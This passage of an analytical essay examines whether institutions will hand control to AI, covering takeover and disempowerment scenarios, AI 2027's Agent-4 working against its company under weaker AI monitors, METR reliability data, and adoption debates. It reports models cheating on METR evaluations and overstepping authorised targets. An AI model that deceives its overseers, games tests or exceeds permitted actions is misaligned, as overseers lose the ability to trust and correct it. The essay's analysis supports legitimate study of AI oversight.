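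Kulveit and colleagues rely on all four premises, but they need a much stronger version of the one about ability, because their mechanism depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work. Competition again drives adoption, since they expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to companies without it. In their account, catastrophe comes from institutions whose aims drift away from human interests, with each failing institution making the others worse. This can happen without any AI system scheming or grabbing power.

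"Gradual" here means without a sudden jump, so the change could still be fast. Kulveit and colleagues set no timetable, but they quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who put a 50% chance on people gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is his own judgement and doesn't come from a model.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it, such as people organising against a technology they have come to fear. The objection is fair, but it applies less to Christiano, who expects popular movements for reform, or to Critch, in whose scenario citizens demand a shutdown. Both assume that the resistance fails. Kulveit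 and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. None of these writers, including Jedlička, shows whether resistance would usually succeed. Jedlička thinks the conflict could itself be one of the most serious disruptions.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, has the shortest timetable. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI overtakes the best human programmers at AI research, and by December it far surpasses people at every mental task. As early as June, most of the staff have nothing useful to add, and the rest work in shifts to keep up with what the AI produced overnight. By September they can "barely follow along", and an AI system called Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including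 its cybersecurity. The older AI systems that check Agent-4's output are much less capable than it is. When researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, the company's leaders hesitate to suspend it because a Chinese rival is two months behind.

*AI 2027* relies heavily on the premises about ability and slow oversight. Adoption is almost immediate inside the AI company OpenBrain, which needs nobody else's permission, but in late 2026 the US Defense Department is still integrating AI slowly because of its procurement rules. The wider handover comes later. In the ending where the race with China continues, OpenBrain's AI still needs permission for major decisions in mid-2028, but the authorities almost always approve what it recommends. The scenario also involves deceptive AI, which the basic argument does not, so evidence against deception would undermine the scenario's ending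 but not the four premises.

AI 2027's authors have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they set in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. That year's events could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, and regulators could do much more in five years.

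In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what they think should happen instead. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and they spend a decade making AI safe while keeping the process reversible. Thomas Larsen, one of the team, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the change should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The plan targets the premises of slow oversight and lock-in, and the team evidently believes governments could still make both false.

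### Handing over on purpose

In these accounts, competition and convenience push institutions into a handover, but people might also choose one because they think it is right. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes this argument and attributes it to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and others. The argument is that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters say, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people who insist on driving are choosing more deaths.

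Mills reported on November 25, 2026, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited earlier public remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources as one possible future. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often spoken in favor of human control and that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

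Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is clearly desirable in many cases. He wants people to supervise AI that helps build its successors, and he would slow or stop some uses that threatened severe job losses.

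Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" and said people must stay in control even as the systems become more capable. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

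Some critics don't accept Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. But Williams defines "handoverism" as the belief that an all-powerful AI should have ultimate control over the future of the species, which is a much stronger position than wanting AI to make certain life-critical decisions. The 2024 passage on distributing resources comes closer to describing government by AI, though Amodei offered it as a possibility and said the AI's choices could derive from human values.

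The case for a deliberate handover is strongest for functions that resemble driving. Car journeys are numerous and fairly alike, and injuries are easy to count, so a good record is strong evidence that the next journey will be safe. A good record proves less when a function's worst failures are rare or when people disagree about what counts as a good decision. Even a proven advantage would only justify letting AI make the decisions, not dismissing the people who check them or giving up the means to take back control. An institution that waited for good evidence and kept both might never develop an oversight gap.

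The three executives' stated positions don't settle most cases between driving a car and governing a country. For example, a system that issues unemployment rulings completes a task each time, but it also exercises the state's power over a citizen. Amodei could approve of it as a task under democratic supervision, and Wang and Altman could approve of it if people remained in control of society as a whole. None of the three has said how many rulings a referee would have to read.

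## First premise: whether AI is able and reliable enough to be given control

*Ability* means a system can do a task at all. *Reliability* means it does the task every time, copes with small changes in conditions, and does limited damage when it fails. Suppose the software in an appeals office gets 90% of its rulings right. If the wrong rulings always involve workers with several employers, the office can send those cases to a referee and leave the rest to the software. If any ruling could be wrong, and a second run on the same file might produce a different one, somebody has to read every case. A test that reports only the share of correct rulings would give both systems the same score.

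### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the *time horizon*, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The time horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

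METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she had concluded that her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

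The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR (2026) had evaluated with the same setup. R&D World reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. The times people need for long tasks are also uncertain. For the version of the test released in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

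A 50% success rate is too low for most critical functions, since an office that makes 10,000 decisions a day would get 5,000 of them wrong. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. But its success curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so the two published horizons imply a rough value for the 99% horizon. The last column below assumes that the curve keeps the same shape for a model with a 40-hour horizon.

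| Success rate required | GPT-5 (2025) | A model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 7 hours |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (extrapolated) | about 9 minutes (extrapolated) |

Nevada's appeals take staff from 10 minutes to several hours without AI. On these figures, a model that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time would succeed at the easiest appeals just under 99% of the time. If the length of task that models can complete 99% of the time also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach two hours in about 14 months.

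That extrapolation is fragile. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. In that range, a tiny change in the success rate therefore changes the estimated horizon a lot, so the 9 minutes in the table could easily be 2 or 30.

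### Work that software can't grade

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when METR grades the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's November update included some work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

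*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. It compares METR-style horizons, which forecasters infer from other benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put real work about a year and a half behind the tests at the pace METR measured. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the lag could be much longer.

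Research at an AI company is unusually open-ended, though, and a lot of work in critical functions is closer to METR's tasks than to Epoch's. A program can check whether a payment matches an invoice, but not whether an employer dismissed someone for misconduct when that depends on which witness the referee believes. Among critical functions, the ability premise therefore looks much stronger for settling payments than for deciding contested appeals.

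### Why small error rates add up

Running a function takes long chains of actions. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and any error ruins the task. The chance that it completes 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so it fails nearly two times in three. Its chance falls to one half after 69 steps. To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, it could afford only about one error in 10,000 steps.

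Agents can check their own work, however. Suppose the agent notices a share *c* of its errors and redoes those steps until it notices nothing wrong. The chance that a step ends with an error still in it is then

0.01 × (1 − c) / (1 − 0.01c)

An agent that catches half its errors completes about 60% of the 100-step tasks. That rises to about 90% if it catches 90% of its errors, and about 99% if it catches 99%. Catching more errors can therefore improve reliability as much as making fewer, which helps to explain how agents that make frequent small mistakes can still finish a week's worth of programming. A coding agent, for example, can run the code, read the error message and try again.

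An agent can't correct a mistaken payment that nobody can recall. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, 5 of the steps are irreversible, and it eventually corrects every mistake in the other 95. Its chance of success is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. All the remaining risk lies in the five irreversible steps, so an institution with few reviewers would do best to put its human checkpoints there.

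Real errors aren't independent either. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64. Because errors cluster this way, an office can find the consistent failures in testing and assign those cases to people. But retrying doesn't help with a task the agent can't do, and an agent that misunderstands a rule will probably approve its own mistake.

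### Testing reliability directly

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the adoption premise, have also tried to measure reliability separately from ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with four co-authors, first circulated in February 2026 and was later revised to include newer models. The revised version tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks in which they could change bookings and issue refunds.

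Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. They also asked the agents how confident they were in each result. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety.

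Their measure of consistent outcomes separates reliability from ability. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times, because users know what to expect from both. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

AI agents' overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while their abilities grew rapidly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some still did worse when the researchers merely rephrased a request. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

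An office could rely on an agent to decide which cases need a person only if the agent's confidence helps identify its mistakes. Recent models were better *calibrated*, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% confidence in every ruling, and is right about 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated and no help in sorting cases. For that, it needs to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call *discrimination*. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not in the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. An official who reviews only the 50 cases an agent finds doubtful may therefore miss others that it got wrong.

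The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The study covers two kinds of work, uses one agent design for each, and relies on an AI judge to assess safety. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also predate GPT-6 Astra, so reliability may have improved sharply since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers some evidence that it has. In a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a failure that matters a great deal for handing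 over control. But this is the company's own test of one kind of misbehaviour, and even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. An agent that oversteps in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without overstepping.

### Agents that run a shop

Benchmark tasks end after hours or days, but anyone running an institution has to deal with the consequences of decisions made a month earlier. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, has tried giving agents this kind of longer-term responsibility on a small scale. In late 2025, it and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with $1,000 to start and a limit of $80 per order (PYMNTS, *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*). Andon Labs then moved on to whole shops and cafés. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, other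 agents handle purchasing, logistics and customers, and people do the physical work but make none of the business decisions.

At the San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time employees. It also chose the goods and set the prices, and it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). At one early count, the shop had taken in only about $2,000. Backlund, of Andon Labs, said Luna could do each task individually but perhaps lacked something more strategic.

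The company's Stockholm café had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly.

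These are anecdotes from single trials in the spring of 2026, and newer models may make better purchases. But the trials suggest that an agent can perform every part of a job and still do the job badly overall. The café survived its mistakes because they were cheap and the staff could see them. Wrong decisions in a benefits office are harder to see, and the people who receive them may not know that anything is wrong.

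### Forecasts and the calls for a slower pace

Today's failures would matter less if much better systems were about to arrive. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

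Everyone who wrote the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one of them who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

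Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the forecast, estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Newsroom America reports the estimate as a possible factor of two. Outsiders can check little of the evidence on this question. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

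If the forecast for virtually all tasks comes true, today's weak scores on judgment will soon be out of date. If the forecast is several years too early, AI could still take over rule-bound work such as processing payments in the meantime. But a system that beats experts on average may still be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent, but two agents that make mistakes equally often can fail in very different ways.

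The heads of the leading laboratories have said that AI's abilities are advancing too fast for safety work. On September 12, 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman replied, "we need to pace the frontier", and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed that the pace should slow.

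Their most definite promises were about inspection. Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Commercial motives are a reason to judge the warning by what the companies do, though they don't make it false. METR's November measurements show no slowdown so far, but two months is too soon to expect one because the companies were already developing some of these models when Amodei wrote.

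### Whether institutions will wait for reliable systems

A bank or a power company has strong reasons not to hand critical work to a system that may give different answers to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues point out that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No test of AI agents comes close to establishing that level of reliability. If institutions insist on evidence in proportion to the stakes, unreliability will slow the handover, no matter how long the tasks AI can finish. Nevada, for example, held back its appeals tool because it wasn't accurate enough.

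Reliability research helps explain how an unreliable tool like Michigan's MiDAS can be put into use. A buyer who tests a tool by running it once on old cases can measure its accuracy but not its consistency, so an unreliable tool can pass. Rabanser and colleagues cite several agents that failed in use after their makers had judged them capable, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

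An office can also have a good reason to acquire an unreliable system. Many programmers adopted AI assistants that still made plenty of mistakes, because a person reviewed the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If the office later replaces the referee's signature with a two-day window for a veto, it starts to depend on the reliability of the same agent it bought as an assistant.

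Agents now break rules less often and are better calibrated, so they may become reliable enough before institutions hand over control. An institution could reasonably accept an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. But consistency and the ability to pick out doubtful cases have improved least, and an office needs both to hand over the easy cases and keep the hard ones.

How long an institution waits before giving AI control will probably depend on who notices when the system fails. A grid operator whose software makes a serious mistake may face a blackout within seconds, and everyone will know who was at fault. In Michigan, the false fraud findings mostly harmed the claimants, so the agency had much less reason to wait.

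## Second premise: whether institutions hand over control quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most institutions to behave more like the cautious grid operator than like Michigan's benefits agency. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that high-stakes work will pass to AI slowly even if AI's abilities improve quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change societies. They expect people to keep control of AI and also think they should. The essay doesn't cover military uses.

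### Why adoption could take decades

The essay separates three processes that run at different speeds. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Diffusion* spreads the products through organisations, which may have to change their structure and rules to use them. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build a better model, a supplier takes a year to turn it into a tool for unemployment appeals, and a state agency takes four years to test the tool, retrain its referees and rewrite its procedures. If faster AI research cut the laboratory's time to a week, the whole process would still take about five years.

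The results of one forecast give this picture some support. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described what AI would look like in 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong, even in direction, which he conceded.

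They argue that diffusion is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, because nobody can easily test a complex model under every condition it will meet. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the newest methods. They also describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

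These examples show that sophisticated methods spread slowly, but institutions don't need them to hand over authority. A simple formula that scores defendants can influence a judge as much as a language model would, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such uses have proliferated. Michigan's MiDAS was also crude, and hospitals were already relying on the sepsis tool when researchers discovered how badly it worked.

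Narayanan and Kapoor base their historical argument on the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine, left everything else as it was, and gained little. The big gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, according to research by the economic historian Paul David. By then owners had realised that they could send power wherever they wanted it, and had rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to train and hire differently and give workers more freedom, and each industry had to work out these changes by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect offices to need a similar reorganisation, and they expect it to be slow because much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads.

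The analogy explains why AI's economic benefits may take decades, but it is less informative about control. Factory owners could and did replace the engine without redesigning the factory, and only the profits were disappointing. A benefits agency could likewise let AI issue rulings within its existing process, long before the agency reorganised or saved much money. An economy could therefore change slowly while some of its institutions gave up operational control quickly.

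Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI: saying exactly what it should do, watching it, auditing it and dealing with its failures, much as factory workers now look after machines. They don't expect people to approve every action because, they write, that arrangement usually turns the human into a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, automatic shutdowns, narrow permissions and reversible actions.

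Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with people who expect a fast handover about approval, but disagree about the next step. They think companies will resist the temptation to let AI do larger and larger tasks unsupervised, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. This argument is convincing where the mistakes hurt the business itself.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

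To electrify, a factory owner had to buy motors and put up a new building. Most offices already have the computers they need for AI, and a supplier can add it in an update. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that use still lags behind availability, because people take time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. This is a good answer for a chatbot that employees can ignore, but a weaker one for an AI agent added to payment software an office already depends on, where one person can change how every payment gets made by choosing a default setting.

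Unlike the dynamo, AI can help with its own adoption. An agent can write the code that connects it to an old database, ask staff about their undocumented routines, and draft the new procedures. This should shorten any step that consists of office work, but it does little to shorten the wait to find out whether a year's denials survive appeal or how a court interprets a new rule.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, takes this reply much further. The pseudonymous writer thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything people can, and has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't, even when the task is managing other AI systems. If that is right, the work of controlling AI need not stay with people either. Narayanan's answer is partly that people can refuse. In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to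 work on?* (2026), he said a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", however well-behaved the AI, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. At this point the forecast depends on institutions taking the advice.

Competition drives the handover in the accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies often race to cut corners on safety, and they list American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation as examples. These races happen when others bear the cost of companies' accidents, and they stop when regulation makes the companies pay. But several of them lasted decades before that happened, and the mining example covers the nineteenth century and the early twentieth. If AI followed the same course, regulation might eventually end the race, but critical functions would still spend many years without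 effective oversight, as the argument for a fast handover predicts.

### What the two have added since

Narayanan's keynote splits diffusion into *early adoption*, when people try out a product, and *adaptation*, when they reorganise their work around it. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. He also proposed a rule of thumb that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without people. A general-purpose agent can help a referee, and a purpose-built controller can balance a power grid by itself, but a general-purpose agent shouldn't decide appeals alone.

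The rule describes what works, but buyers may ignore it. Narayanan himself observed that many companies rushed to automate their business processes with agents and are now discovering the limits, the costs and even the legal liabilities. Although these problems support his view of the technology, the companies' haste supports the premise that institutions hand over control quickly.

But he said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* reports that in August the two published early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Other researchers disagree about how close the discontinuity is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more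 competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. So someone who thinks the technology could arrive within three years may still expect it to take much longer to spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. That now looks less likely than it did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Their lead was similarly small in the spring of 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that. A tie doesn't refute the prediction. If AI pulled ahead, the essay's argument about adoption would still hold, but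 its claim that people using AI will remain as capable as AI alone would be harder to defend.

They also accept that slow diffusion offers limited protection. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal at all. He accepts their account of jobs but thinks AI's dangers may call for extraordinary government action. Their May 2026 reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, and recommends strengthening society's defences. Such attackers could also speed up handovers. A bank that would rather wait may find that its staff can't keep up with attackers using AI, and let an AI system run its defences sooner than it had planned.

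### What the adoption figures measure

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit from AI.

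These figures fit a technology spreading at an ordinary pace. A talk to historians that How to Think About Technology (2026) published in November describes people adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". But the surveys measure how many people or companies use AI, while the adoption premise is about what the AI is allowed to do.

At one hypothetical insurer, all 500 employees use a chatbot every day to polish their letters, but it makes no decisions. At another, employees never use a chatbot, but an AI system proposes an outcome for every claim and a manager signs off. A survey of employees would record daily use by everyone at the first company and perhaps only one person at the second. A survey of businesses would count each company once. If the second insurer then let the system settle claims without the manager's signature, the business survey would record no change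 and the employee survey might record a fall.

Counting users can also exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. To measure delegated authority, a survey would have to ask which decisions take effect without a person's approval, how much harm they could do, and whether anyone can undo them. Nobody collects this data across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use "one of the most critical data gaps we have today".

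Another survey they cite, a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, suggests that some institutions are making room for AI before it is ready. It found that 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. Some of the 21% may have wanted to cut jobs anyway and found AI a convenient explanation. Whatever the motive, a company that cuts staff before adopting AI has fewer people left to supervise it.

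### Driverless taxis

Better technology lets self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the technology further. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that this loop took more than two decades, because each round put more people at risk and developers could expand only a little at a time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, completed a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself.

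Regulators added stages of their own. California requires separate permission to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to carry paying passengers. In 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company's taxi business never recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast Waymo, which was more cautious and leads the industry, with Cruise and with Uber, which gave up its self-driving unit after safety failures. They think caution helped Waymo win. It may have, but Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company, Alphabet.

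Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those miles provide a lot of evidence about injuries but much less about deaths. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would have had only three or four fatal accidents over the same distance.

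On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its taxis running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

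Waymo needs human approval before it drives without a safety driver or takes paying passengers, but nobody at the company or in the state government approves a car's lane changes. Engineers build limits into the car to control individual actions, and the permits keep the cars' total authority from growing faster than the evidence about them. The freeway ban shows that officials can also take back part of that authority and leave the rest. That decision was easier because passengers who want to use the freeway can still find a human driver.

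### Coding at AI companies

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, only about four years after the release of ChatGPT. The companies didn't need a regulator's approval. They built the tools themselves, tried them on their own work, and could usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version.

AI can write code without controlling what gets released. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the result and answering for it. They say AI has mainly shortened the second stage. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

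A rough calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. Narayanan estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If AI made that third eight times faster and left the rest alone, the time for each release would fall to

2/3 + (1/3)/8 ≈ 0.71

of what it was, and a team could produce about 41% more releases. The 30% in the study is not far below that, although eight times as many lines doesn't mean exactly eight times the speed.

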